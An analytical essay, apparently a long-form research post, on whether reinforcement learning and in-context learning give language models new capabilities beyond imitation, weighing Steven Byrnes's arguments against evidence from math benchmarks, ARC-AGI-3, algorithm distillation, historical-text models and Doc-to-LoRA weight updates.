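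Those numbers are too small to settle whether reinforcement extends what a model can do. The reinforced model solved 5 questions that the original never solved, and the reverse happened once. If a coin toss decided each of these 6 questions, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22 percent of the time. The evidence is stronger when the reinforced model is compared with the one trained by imitation. It solved 9 questions that the imitation model never solved, and the reverse again happened once, a split that would occur by chance about 2 percent of the time. So reinforcement taught the model something that demonstrations of the same tasks did not. Zhai and colleagues still conclude that training mainly shifted the model towards strategies it already had, and that the model improved most at using what it found.

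Some of the evidence for Byrnes is also weaker than it seems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 school-level word problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and gave the original model 64 attempts at each. The original model solved all 29, but it succeeded on 23.5 percent of single attempts, so these problems were not far beyond its ability. The same paper found that short training mainly taught the model to lay out its answers properly. Another 2,000 training steps raised accuracy from 30.0 to 40.8 percent even under lenient marking, which the paper interpreted as a modest improvement in reasoning.

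*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that when every attempt in a group fails, the model gets no signal to learn from, even though these are the examples that most need new reasoning. It proposes a curriculum, which it claims can help a model exceed the limits of its base model. If so, the limit that Yue and colleagues found may be partly due to how developers choose problems.

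On present evidence, Byrnes is mostly right about the ingredients. An interpretability paper he cites, co-written by Google DeepMind's Neel Nanda, also concludes that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning methods it already has, such as backtracking or questioning an assumption. Byrnes admits that this paper and the studies of repeated sampling are old for the field and used models well behind the leading ones. A reader of his July post asked whether anyone had given a leading 2026 base model a thousand attempts at current problems. That is the right experiment, but outsiders usually can't run it because companies rarely release those base models.

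### A small amount of well-aimed information

Byrnes also argues from how much information each kind of training supplies. In pretraining, every token corrects the model's prediction. In reinforcement learning, the model may write thousands of tokens before it learns only whether the answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, a University of Oxford analysis, estimates that reinforcement learning supplies roughly a millionth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining does, at current margins. Byrnes roughly estimates that reinforcement learning might supply only 0.01 percent of the information even if it used half of a model's training compute.

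Reinforcement learning may need only a little feedback to make a language model much more capable. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. Marking each attempt right or wrong provides at most one bit, so the marks total less than a megabyte, yet they helped raise the model's score on the AIME, a math competition, by more than 60 percentage points.

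Millidge, in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), explains this by the content of the information. Pretraining teaches a model to predict every word, including many that have nothing to do with solving a problem, while a reward depends only on success. He points out that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts corrects it at every token, but works less well than reinforcement learning on similar attempts. If the amount of information were what counted, imitation should work better.

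Millidge's explanation also supports much of what Byrnes says. A few bits of information from reinforcement learning can move a good model a short distance in exactly the right direction, but they can't teach a model language from nothing. Before using reinforcement learning on harder tasks, developers often add a stage of "mid-training", in which the model learns to predict examples of the behaviour they want, because otherwise too few attempts would succeed. Millidge adds that reinforcement learning for language models doesn't yet have to explore much, because pretraining has already given the model so many things to try.

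The share of computing that companies use for reinforcement learning doesn't settle whether capability comes from imitation or from reinforcement, and nobody outside the companies seems to know what that share is. Byrnes has given two figures, neither of them reliable. He first wrote that he vaguely remembered hearing more than 50 percent. He changed this to 20 percent after a reader said that an AI system had guessed about that much, but he allowed that it could still be more than half.

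Another reader asked why companies would spend even 20 percent on reinforcement learning if it is so inefficient. Byrnes replied that it makes a small change that companies care about a great deal. Imitation would take much less computing, so they use it to get the same change whenever a better model exists to copy, but they can't overtake the best existing model by copying it. Byrnes's concession is important because it means that the leading models' advantage in reasoning depends on reinforcement learning, even if most of their knowledge doesn't.

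Byrnes also argues from the written reasoning of current models. Reward usually depends on the final answer, so reinforcement learning by itself gives a model no reason to keep its chain of thought readable. If reinforcement had transformed the models, he says, their reasoning should have drifted towards gibberish, but people can still mostly follow it. However, developers sometimes reward readability directly. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek rewarded the next version for staying in one language and accepted slightly lower performance. Readable reasoning is therefore only weak evidence that reinforcement has changed little. One of Byrnes's readers added that a chess master can explain a new idea in ordinary words, so familiar language doesn't rule out unfamiliar thinking.

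### The mathematics of 2026

If language models depended on having seen similar solutions, research mathematics should have been among the last things they could do. FrontierMath Tier 4, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a set of roughly research-level problems whose answers a program can check. When it appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent. Epoch later corrected many faulty problems, leaving 43. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the corrected set in September 2026 and then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

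These problems had known answers because mathematicians wrote them as a test. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts of new mathematics written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the collection includes a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for a special class of objects. It also reports OpenAI's warning that the results without a formal proof could contain errors. A Lean proof guarantees that the stated theorem follows from its assumptions, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. Independent mathematicians have had almost no time to do that or to judge how important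 the results are.

Even if only the formally checked results hold up, they are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of Byrnes's view. He has said that a language model's output is 99 percent explained by what humans would output in similar circumstances, but no human had written these proofs. He can reply that humans had written the parts, since a proof may be new as a whole even if every step is familiar, as in his 20-step example.

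Byrnes had already given two further replies when discussing earlier results. One came in the spring, when a reader cited a new system that seemed to make mathematical progress much as people do. Byrnes answered that the system used the proof checker Lean to learn which of its proofs were valid, whereas people invented mathematics long before proof checkers existed. He thought human mathematicians were doing something harder, because they had to work out for themselves which arguments to trust.

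Human mathematicians had some outside help, since they could test a formula on examples and colleagues could find their mistakes. But those colleagues had the same kind of brain, and none of them had an infallible judge. The reply has less force within mathematics, because developers only have to supply Lean once. It can then check any formal proof, including proofs that no person could have written, so supplying it is much less like giving a model the answers. Business and politics have no equivalent, so a model that depends on one may not be able to improve there in the same way. Byrnes's point is therefore a better reason to doubt that success in mathematics will spread than to discount that success.

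His second reply is that solving problems differs from inventing concepts. In the discussion under his July post, he says that mathematicians who study a new AI-generated proof can usually understand it fairly quickly with ideas they already have or can find in textbooks. He contrasts this with a teenager who spends years going from her first lessons in number theory to the Langlands programme, a large set of conjectures connecting number theory with other fields. Mathematicians took about 200 years to develop those ideas. Byrnes doesn't think reinforcement learning on language models does anything comparable, although he notes that AlphaZero went beyond centuries of human ideas about chess and Go in a few days.

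A reader objected that most mathematical discoveries also rearrange existing ideas, perhaps adding one small new one. Byrnes accepted this for small enough advances but not for the whole history of mathematics. The distinction is fair, but it sets a very high standard, since almost no individual mathematician creates a field either. It would be easier to test whether models introduce definitions that mathematicians then adopt because they make other problems easier. Earlier in 2026, Byrnes said that mathematicians seemed to agree this wasn't happening. The October manuscripts came later, and it will take time to see whether anyone uses their ideas.

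### A proportion without a natural unit

Today's finished language models are trained by both imitation and reinforcement, so how much of their capability comes from each is a matter of degree, and it varies between tasks. A model relies almost entirely on pretraining to name the capital of France, but much more on reinforcement to find a long proof. It is less clear how to calculate each share.

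Byrnes suggests measuring training in "bits of selection", or how much it narrows down the possible outputs. In an invented example, pretraining raises the chance of completing a task from practically zero to 0.1 percent, which takes 322 bits, and reinforcement learning raises it from 0.1 to 90 percent, which takes 10 bits. This measure has the same weakness as his earlier example with a difficult proof, because pretraining's share depends mostly on how long the answer is.

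Exam scores instead suggest that reinforcement matters more, but they can't be divided into a share from each stage of training. Without reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's AIME score would fall from 77.9 to 15.6 percent, a loss of 62.3 points. Without pretraining, it would presumably fall to about zero, a loss of 77.9 points. The two losses add up to far more than the final score because each stage depends on the other.

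Byrnes also suggests comparing how much each stage changes the weights or the model's output probabilities. According to a colleague's summary of such research, passed on by one of his readers, post-training changes rather little. But as Millidge points out, a small change to the weights of a large model can cause a big change in behaviour. The AIME experiment is a smaller-scale example, in which 4 percent of tokens made a big difference.

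A more useful measure might be how many attempts the base model needs to match one attempt by the trained model. If the base model solves a problem 1 percent of the time and the trained model 50 percent, the base model needs 69 attempts. Training has made the model much more reliable, but the base model could already solve the problem. In Byrnes's 20-step example, the base model would need about 4 × 10¹⁹ attempts, so for practical purposes the ability is new. Companies could estimate this number for problems of different lengths and at different points in training, using the success rate on each step where they can't measure success on the whole problem. If the number kept rising steeply with more reinforcement learning, imitation would explain less and less of what the models can do, even though pretraining would still account for nearly all of the information in them.

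Developers could test whether reinforcement can teach a model a subject without human writing on it by removing a branch of mathematics, and everything that depends on it, from the pretraining data and then training the model with a proof checker. Byrnes thinks it is an open question whether checkable rewards are enough in a field far from anything people have thought about, and says he doesn't recall seeing it demonstrated. If the model rebuilt the missing subject and extended it, his contrast between imitation and reinforcement would no longer separate language models from brains. If it kept failing despite plenty of computing and suitable problems, he would have much better evidence for a real dividing line than the size of pretraining's share.

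## Whether learning inside the context window is lifelong learning

A finished language model's weights are fixed, so anything new it picks up during a task has to stay in its context window. Developers still get a lot out of this, because their coding agents can read documentation, try something, see it fail and do better on the next attempt. Transformer describes learning as what happens when a model updates its weights, and by that definition none of this counts. But the second of the four criteria, lifelong learning, only requires a system to keep acquiring lasting knowledge and skills and to build later learning on earlier learning. It doesn't specify where the system keeps the knowledge. The claim that the context window can't support lifelong learning therefore needs an argument, and Byrnes published one on 16 March 2026.

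### What Byrnes means by "real" continual learning

Byrnes means the kind of learning that changes AlphaZero over a million games against itself, or a person over 20 years in a new career. It brings new ways of thinking about the world as well as new information. It can start from nothing and continue indefinitely, because each thing learned makes the next one possible. It also doesn't need an expert to copy, since a program can become good at an Atari game by trial and error alone.

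He thinks most discussion of language models treats the problem as forgetting, which people propose to fix with longer context windows or better notes. These help a model keep track of information, but he says no set of notes could replace the 20 years a 15-year-old needs to become a world expert, and no context window could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

When a reader suggested that a model with a database of facts was already a continual learner, Byrnes replied with a thought experiment about Grog, a man from 30,000 BC. Grog has a database drawn from 1,000 textbooks and is asked to invent a cheaper lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. One entry gives the safe energy of a pulsed laser beam, but Grog doesn't know what a laser or a nanosecond is. He would need years of study before he could use the database. A person today would be just as helpless with textbooks from 2100.

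Textbooks contain organised explanations as well as lists of facts, as the reader objected, but Grog would still have to work through the explanations, and his brain would change as he did. The dispute is about whether a model with fixed weights can do anything equivalent.

### A transformer that watches another program learn

Byrnes's main example is the deep Q-network, a DeepMind program from 2013 that learned to play Atari games. The network receives the screen and estimates how much future reward will follow each possible move. Its training rule, which adjusts the network's weights, is similar to the one for the mouse in the maze. The program begins with random weights and plays terribly, but improves steadily over millions of moves.

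Suppose engineers train a transformer to predict every move a deep Q-network makes while learning the game Breakout over a million steps. They then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. The Q-network would keep improving over the next 10 million moves. Byrnes says the transformer wouldn't keep improving to the point where it played far better than anything in its training data, and in quite different ways, even if its context window could hold all 10 million moves.

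Byrnes's reason is that training a transformer finds only the forward pass that comes closest to the behaviour in its training data. To match the deep Q-network, this forward pass would have to use temporary activity and fixed weights to reproduce the effect of another network changing its weights millions of times. Byrnes says that, in practice, the only way to find out what millions of learning steps lead to is to carry them out. He accepts that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power, which could consider every possible program, would eventually find the deep Q-network's own code and run it.

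If he is right, the frozen model is limited by the standard transformer architecture rather than by imitation. As one commenter pointed out, a transformer trained by reinforcement learning would have the same number of layers and equally fixed weights. Developers can change the architecture without giving up pretraining on human text.

Another commenter wondered why Byrnes was so certain, since the same reasoning might have ruled out models doing eight hours of an expert programmer's work, and they now sometimes can. Byrnes answered that this work would involve learning for most people, but not for someone who had already read 2 billion lines of code. He may be right, but people can only tell whether a task requires a model to learn once they know whether the model can do it, so the distinction doesn't help them predict the next success.

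### How a forward pass can imitate training

A transformer can imitate a small amount of weight updating within a single forward pass. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald et al., 2022) showed this using problems in which a model sees pairs of numbers (xᵢ, yᵢ) and has to predict y for a new x. The hidden rule is y = wx, with a different w for each problem.

An ordinary program would start with w = 0 and adjust it to reduce the squared error. With a step size of η, one adjustment gives

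w = η Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ

so the prediction for a new x is

wx = η Σᵢ (x · xᵢ) yᵢ

This is the attention formula without the softmax. The new x is the query, the old xᵢ are the keys, and the yᵢ, multiplied by η, are the values. One attention layer can therefore make the same prediction that the program would make after one step of training, without any change to the layer's own weights.

Suppose the pairs are (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), and η is 0.05. One step gives w = 0.05 × 28 = 1.4. For x = 4, the prediction is then 5.6, and the right answer is 8. A second layer can perform a second step, which raises the prediction to 7.28, and a third raises it to 7.78. Von Oswald and colleagues trained small transformers on such problems and found that they behaved much as this construction predicts.

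Byrnes accepts the result. He allows that future language models might reproduce what a country of human geniuses could work out in one minute, but not what they could work out in 100 years. He later explained that the one-minute limit reflected people's abilities more than models', because people can't learn much in a minute either.

If each layer takes about one step, a network with 100 layers can take about 100 steps in a forward pass, far fewer than the millions a deep Q-network needs. But a transformer doesn't have to use the slow method. In the example above, a step size of 1/14 would have reached the right answer immediately. Nobody knows of a comparable shortcut for learning Breakout, let alone a new science.

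### Reading about linear algebra for the first time

Byrnes often uses a thought experiment about linear algebra, the mathematics of grids of numbers called matrices. In it, developers train a language model on data that contains no linear algebra and nothing that depends on it. Then they put several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model couldn't develop the subject further or answer tricky questions that go beyond the books.

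He says the difficulty is that the concepts all depend on one another. A sentence from the middle of the textbook connects terms that mean nothing to someone new to the subject. A student goes back and does exercises, and after some weeks the sentence makes sense because her brain has changed. The model instead reads it "with fresh eyes" at every forward pass.

His argument depends on how information moves through a transformer. Layer 7's calculation for one token can use layer 6's output for earlier tokens, but layer 7's output can't reach layer 4, either for the same token or for a later one. Suppose a reader has to understand matrices before matrix multiplication, and multiplication before eigenvectors, the directions that a matrix stretches without turning. Each stage uses some of the layers, and the forward pass ends when none are left.

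A model can do longer calculations by writing, because each token it produces goes back in at the bottom layer and starts another complete pass. After writing 1,000 tokens, a 34-layer model has done up to 34,000 layers of calculation in sequence. This is a large part of why chains of thought work so well.

However, only the chosen token passes from the top layer of one pass to the bottom layer of the next. If the vocabulary has 131,072 tokens, that choice carries at most log₂ 131,072 = 17 bits. By comparison, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, a small model trained on old books, represents each position with 2,176 numbers, according to its model card. At 16 bits per number, that is 34,816 bits, or 2,048 times as much as one token can carry. Both bit counts are upper limits, because the numbers partly duplicate one another and most tokens are fairly predictable.

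A commenter argued that writing could be enough, because the model might work out something about matrices and write a clear explanation that its early layers could then take in quickly. Byrnes replied that the textbooks already contain clear explanations, so the model's notes only make the textbook longer. If no possible textbook can get the model to understand eigenvectors in one forward pass, a textbook with notes at the end can't either. A human student's notes are useful to her because she was learning while she wrote them. If she could send them back to herself before the course, she would still need weeks to learn the subject.

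### Replies to the argument from depth

Byrnes's opponent in this exchange doubted that changing a model's weights differs much from adding to its stored activity. While a transformer writes, the software stores the keys and values of all the earlier tokens, and every new token draws on them. Attention without the softmax gives the same result as the classic model of associative memory, in which each new memory changes the connections between neurons. The text so far therefore affects the next token much as a change in the weights would.

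Another reader doubted that this helps with depth. The stored activity from the early layers has had little processing, and only later layers can use the heavily processed activity from higher layers. The opponent agreed that the tokens form a bottleneck but thought language models might work well enough despite it.

A good explanation can shorten the chain of steps, which Byrnes's reply doesn't fully take into account. The formal definition of an eigenvector is useless to a model that hasn't worked through matrices. But a model trained on no mathematics beyond traditional geometry could probably interpret "a direction that doesn't turn when the plane is stretched", because every word refers to something already in its weights. The model could use as many forward passes as needed to find such a sentence, and reading it would then take few layers. It is much less clear that this could work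 for hundreds of interdependent concepts, most of which have no everyday equivalent.

The opponent expected reinforcement learning to help models write useful explanations. As tasks get longer, a model that learns during the task earns more reward. Training could therefore favour models that write explanations suited to their own early layers, notice when an explanation isn't working and look for another. The opponent conceded that current models were bad at this and that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to produce the skill. They also questioned how much of this skill AI research needs, since statistics and machine learning already have well-developed concepts that pretraining covers.

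Developers could also remove the bottleneck by changing the design. One commenter imagined a transformer whose first layer receives the last layer's activity from the previous token. The commenter argued that such a model could understand new concepts even with fixed weights, because the weights would only need to contain a method of learning, and the understanding would happen in the changing activity.

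Byrnes accepts that a network with fixed weights and a large enough internal state could, in principle, do lifelong learning. But he has "a rather strong belief" that training would never find such a network, or that the network would be hopelessly slow to run. His argument therefore depends on what training can find, which researchers have tried to test by training networks to learn.

### Training a transformer on records of learning

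The best-known attempt is DeepMind's *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The researchers recorded reinforcement-learning programs as they improved at a task, and trained a transformer to predict each action from the history before it. Each history covers many episodes, or tries at the task, so a transformer that predicts it well has to predict the improvement too. When the researchers gave the transformer new tasks and kept its weights fixed, its performance improved from one episode to the next, and many readers concluded that it had learned a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

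*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's In-context RL paper*, a post on LessWrong, offers a much simpler explanation. In one of the environments, Dark Room, the agent moves around a 9 × 9 grid and gets a reward for reaching a hidden goal, which stays in the same place from one episode to the next. The researchers counted the 81 possible goals as 81 tasks. Once the history includes a rewarded episode, it shows where the goal is. A transformer could do well just by returning to the place where the last reward came, or wandering if there hasn't been one.

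The same rule could explain why a transformer trained only on expert play did worse. Experts always reach the goal, so every episode in its training data ended in a reward. The transformer had no examples of what to do after a failure, and may have kept going to the same spot. The post's author would have been impressed if a transformer trained on Dark Room had learned a game about collecting keys and opening boxes.

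The context windows also seem to have been short. The author compared the paper's graphs and guessed that in a larger maze the window held one or two episodes of 50 steps each. Older episodes dropped out, so by the end the transformer was probably relying on one or two good runs. That is enough when the goal never moves, but not in a large, partly random world, where an agent has to combine evidence from many attempts.

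Byrnes makes a related complaint about this line of research. Suppose he watches a friend spend an hour and 20 attempts finding a video-game boss's weak point, and then beats the boss himself in 5 minutes. He has learned how to beat the boss but not how to learn. To show that a transformer has learned how to learn, researchers could cut off its training records well before the teacher program reached its best performance. If the transformer kept improving past anything in the records, as the teacher would have, it would have learned a learning algorithm. Byrnes says he hasn't seen anyone report this.

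A reader had offered him a paper on general-purpose learning agents as a counterexample, but conceded after some discussion that its main graph didn't show the student overtaking its teacher. The reader's other example, OmniRL, is harder to dismiss. Its developers trained it on many randomly generated worlds instead of 81 versions of one room. According to the reader, it then adapted to standard test problems unlike those worlds and kept improving with experience. It can handle only problems with a limited set of distinct situations and actions, and it doesn't beat good programs trained specifically for each problem. But if the reader's account is right, the simple rule that explains Dark Room can't explain OmniRL.

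A model with fixed weights can also handle some of the standard tests of continual learning. Ordinary training on a series of tasks tends to overwrite what the network learned from earlier ones. *Recasting Continual Learning as Sequence Modeling* instead treats the series as one long sequence for a transformer to read. In experiments on seven benchmarks, this proved an attractive alternative. In many such benchmarks, a system learns a few new categories of image at a time, so they test retention much more than the ability to build one concept on another.

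Another of Byrnes's readers ran a small version of the test for going beyond the training records. They used an AI coding tool to train an LSTM to imitate a standard method of choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. The training records lasted 50 steps, but the network kept learning correctly for 100. The method it imitated only has to store how often it has tried each machine and the average payout, whereas a deep Q-network changes a very large number of weights as it learns. The result suggests that a fixed network can learn a learning algorithm that has little to store, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of algorithms that have much more to store.

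### Unfamiliar games

The most impressive recent evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games from the ARC Prize Foundation. An agent gets no instructions and has to experiment to find out what its actions do and what its goal is. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to gather its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem it was trying to solve. The games test both abilities on a small scale.

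People can solve all of the games. When the foundation released them in March 2026, the best language model scored 0.5 percent, according to the foundation's revised paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In July, the foundation reported a score of 30.16 percent for Claude Opus 5 in *Claude Opus 5*. In September, it published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

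The two scores came out on the same day and differ because they used different harnesses, the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves. ARC Prize uses the 62.7 percent score for comparisons because it came from the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. The other harness let Astra use context-management features designed by OpenAI. In general, such features decide what the model can still see as a session gets longer, for instance by replacing old turns with a summary.

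The surrounding software raised Astra's score by 37 points, which suggests that its weights already contained most of the skill it needed to learn these games. With the standard software, it often failed to retain or use what it had found out. OpenAI's engineers designed a general method of handling the context, but the model still had to discover the rules of each game. One could object that the engineers, rather than the model, solved the memory problem, but evolution likewise gave people a memory system before they learned anything.

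These scores are good evidence against the broad claim that language models can only reuse what was in their training data. They are weaker evidence against Byrnes's claim, because a game that people can pick up without instruction demands much less learning than linear algebra. It's unclear how the models improved so much between March and September. OpenAI may have trained Astra on many similar games. If so, reinforcement learning would have produced a model that learns in its context window, as Byrnes's opponent predicted, but only for games of roughly that kind.

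### Notes in place of changed weights

For a model to learn a job over several months, developers have to save what it learns in each session. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, another blog post, claims that notes can do this well enough for most practical purposes. After each task, the model writes a few short memories, such as which language a company prefers, that are always included in its context window. It also writes detailed documentation that later copies of the model can look up when needed.

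The post estimates how long a model could keep adding memories to its context window before running out of space. A model with a context window of a million tokens might set aside half of it for the current task, leaving 500,000 for memories. If it does 10 tasks a day and each adds 1,000 tokens, the space lasts 50 days. If it adds only 1,000 tokens a day, the space lasts 500 days. By then the developer will probably have released a better model, which could take over the notes and shorten them.

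Models have so far been poor at writing notes for later copies of themselves, partly because they have to guess what a fresh copy won't know. The post proposes training this skill with reinforcement learning. One copy of the model would do a task and write notes, and other copies would attempt more tasks with those notes available. The reward would depend on how well all the copies did, minus a penalty for long notes. Most of the later tasks would be similar to the original, but about 10 percent would be unrelated, so that models would also learn when to ignore a note. The post's author hadn't tried this.

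A comment on the post describes a method for handling long texts called recursive language models. The software stores the text outside the context window, and the model writes code to search it or passes sections to other copies of itself. With GPT-5, this improved results even on texts that fit in the window. The typical cost was similar, but the method took several times as long. As with Astra, the same weights did better with better access to the same information.

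Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI goes further than the post. He is quoted in Transformer as saying that developers only need to keep scaling their systems to get something indistinguishable from human continual learning. The post's author expects notes to supply the right information but not to make a system more intelligent. New ability would come with the next model, after ordinary training. The author asks what else a company would need in practice, and for answering telephones or maintaining software, it may need very little. Byrnes's sealed community of geniuses would need more, because no outside laboratory would be sending in better models.

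### Models that know only old books

The linear algebra experiment is possible in principle. Several groups have built language models close to what it requires by training them only on text from before a certain date, so later discoveries should be new to the models.

The closest test so far used talkie, a model with 13 billion weights. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, when there were no digital computers (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They then asked a series of such models to write short Python programs, giving each model a few example programs in the context window and 100 attempts at each problem.

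Some attempts worked, but every correct program was either a single line, such as one that adds two numbers, or a small change to one of the examples. In the best one, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoding function. It copied the first function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that it understood inverse functions. Performance improved slowly with model size, and all the models remained far behind those trained on the web, which contains a lot of code.

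This seems to be what Byrnes would predict. But benchmark results in *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) show that these models are weak in general. Both tests in the table are multiple-choice, and guessing would score about 25 percent. ARC-Easy is unrelated to ARC-AGI-3.

| Model | Training text | Weights (billions) | School science (ARC-Easy) | Choosing a continuation (HellaSwag) |
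|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | up to 1900 | 3.29 | 36.7% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.24 | 43.3% | 36.1% |
| talkie | up to 1930 | 13 | 55.8% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | up to 2019 | 1.55 | 50.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | up to 2025 | 4 | 77.4% | 65.9% |

The best of the historical models is only slightly ahead of GPT-2 XL, which has about an eighth as many weights. When Levine and colleagues removed test questions about things that didn't exist when talkie's training texts were written, its disadvantage against an otherwise identical model trained on modern text shrank by about half. They also found that old texts transcribed by conventional software gave only 30 percent of the learning efficiency of the same texts transcribed by people. A model this weak might fail to learn Python from examples even if in-context learning has no fundamental limit.

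A whole textbook also wouldn't fit in TypewriterLM's context window of 8,192 tokens or GPT-1900's of 2,048. Linear algebra is too old for the purpose, since mathematicians such as Arthur Cayley were developing it in the nineteenth century, the period that supplies most of TypewriterLM's training text. Later facts also get into the models. Although its training text was supposed to end in 1930, talkie has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

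Researchers could avoid most of these problems, and test the strongest models, by inventing a new subject instead of removing an old one. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) does this with unfamiliar physical frameworks. The test has separate stages for induction, formulation, prediction and review, because a correct final answer doesn't show whether a model has reasoned or remembered a similar problem. However, an invented physics would usually still rely on familiar mathematics, so it may demand less new understanding than learning linear algebra from scratch.

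Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, removed an old concept, the number zero, from a language model's training. They filtered a collection of web pages to exclude all arithmetic, which left 45 percent of the documents. They trained a model the size of GPT-2 on these, then on sums with single digits, such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. No sum contained zero as a number, although the symbol appeared at the end of answers such as 10. The model learned these sums but couldn't do new ones that included zero, such as 2 + 6 + 0. Two larger models with a billion weights each, for which all the digits were new symbols, did no better.

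The researchers then mixed some sums with zero into the 10,000 training examples. With 64 of these sums, the model got more than 60 percent of new sums with zero right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90 percent right. A model that had never been trained on language needed about twice as many to do equally well.

The result suggests that a small network can learn a missing concept quickly when training changes its weights, but it doesn't show that the weights have to change. Zeng and colleagues didn't put the 64 examples or an explanation of zero in the context window, and their models had no chance to write out reasoning before answering. They also point out that people took more than 2,000 years to get from a Babylonian symbol for an empty place to a definition of zero as a number, so failing to invent it from 10,000 sums hardly distinguishes the models from people.

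## Whether a language model that updates its weights has crossed the line

Byrnes's arguments against learning in the context window assume that a model's weights stay fixed during use, but engineers can update them. In the discussion under *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he accepts that if a program could keep collecting new data and successfully training a language model on it, that would be continual learning, but he leaves open whether anyone could build one. The second criterion therefore depends on what methods for updating weights can achieve.

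### Why networks forget

The oldest obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new erases what a network learned earlier. Suppose a network has two weights, both starting at 0. It multiplies each weight by an input and adds the results. It first has to output 2 for the inputs (1, 1), and training settles on weights of 1 and 1. Next it has to output 3 for the inputs (1, 0). Only the first weight affects this answer, so training raises it to 3. The network now outputs 4 for (1, 1) instead of 2. Weights of 3 and −1 would have given both right answers, but nothing in the second round of training moved the second weight to −1.

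IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes three kinds of remedy. Replay mixes old examples with the new ones, which here would give weights of 3 and −1. Regularisation limits changes to the weights that earlier tasks depend on most. The third adds new weights for new skills.

Forgetting can also be incomplete. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers trained models on one fact after another, each time updating weights that earlier facts had already changed. When a model stopped giving a fact in its answers, the probabilities it assigned sometimes still showed a trace of it. Models also applied a new fact better to unfamiliar questions after training on varied examples of it rather than one repeated statement.

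### Turning a document into a weight update

Suppose a company wants a model to answer questions about its staff handbook without loading the handbook into the context window each time. One established method is context distillation, in which one copy of the model receives the handbook and a question, while a second copy receives only the question. Training adjusts the second copy's weights until it assigns each token about the same probability as the first copy does. Every document requires new questions and a new training run.

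Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network, to produce the result of distillation in one step. The language model reads the document, and the hypernetwork converts its internal activity into a small weight update called a LoRA adapter. If W is one of the model's grids of weights, the adapted grid is

W′ = W + αBA

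where α is a scaling factor, B is a tall, narrow grid and A is a short, wide one. A grid of 2,304 by 9,216 weights has about 21 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, they have only 92,160 between them. Such low-rank updates usually move a model less than full retraining does, which also reduces forgetting.

The researchers trained the hypernetwork on about 3.2 million passages, mostly from educational web pages. They adjusted it until the adapted model answered much the same without the passage as the original model did with the passage. On SQuAD, a reading test whose answers are phrases from a passage, the adapted model scored 82.5 percent as high as the original did with the passage in view. The update took less than a second, while distillation with generated questions took more than 100 seconds.

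Results were mixed for longer documents. The table shows each score as a percentage of the same model's score while reading the document, which the researchers shortened where necessary.

| Test | Doc-to-LoRA (about 0.2 seconds) | Distillation with 25 questions (about 7 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 85.7% | 74.5% |
| MultiFieldQA | 48.1% | 52.8% |
| QASPER | 53.4% | 48.0% |

Doc-to-LoRA has no mechanism for protecting old knowledge. To measure the effect, the researchers replaced the SQuAD passages with the sentence "You are a useful assistant" and asked the same questions, so the model had to answer from memory. It scored 0.201 with the sentence in its context window and 0.096 when the hypernetwork had turned the sentence into a weight update. Charakorn and colleagues suspect that the hypernetwork learned to produce updates for answering questions about the document, because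 its training included no other questions. The loss is reversible because the original weights remain intact and the software can remove the adapter.

When a reader offered Doc-to-LoRA as a sign of progress, Byrnes called the ideas cool but said they weren't "real" continual learning. The design supports him, because the hypernetwork splits a long document into chunks and always uses the original model to read each one separately. The update for chapter 12 of a textbook therefore comes from a model that hasn't learned chapter 11. The hypernetwork also learns to reproduce what the model can do with a document in its context window, so if the model can't understand a linear algebra textbook there, the update will reproduce that failure. Engineers could have the updated model read the next chapter, but they would then need to stop the damage to old knowledge from accumulating.

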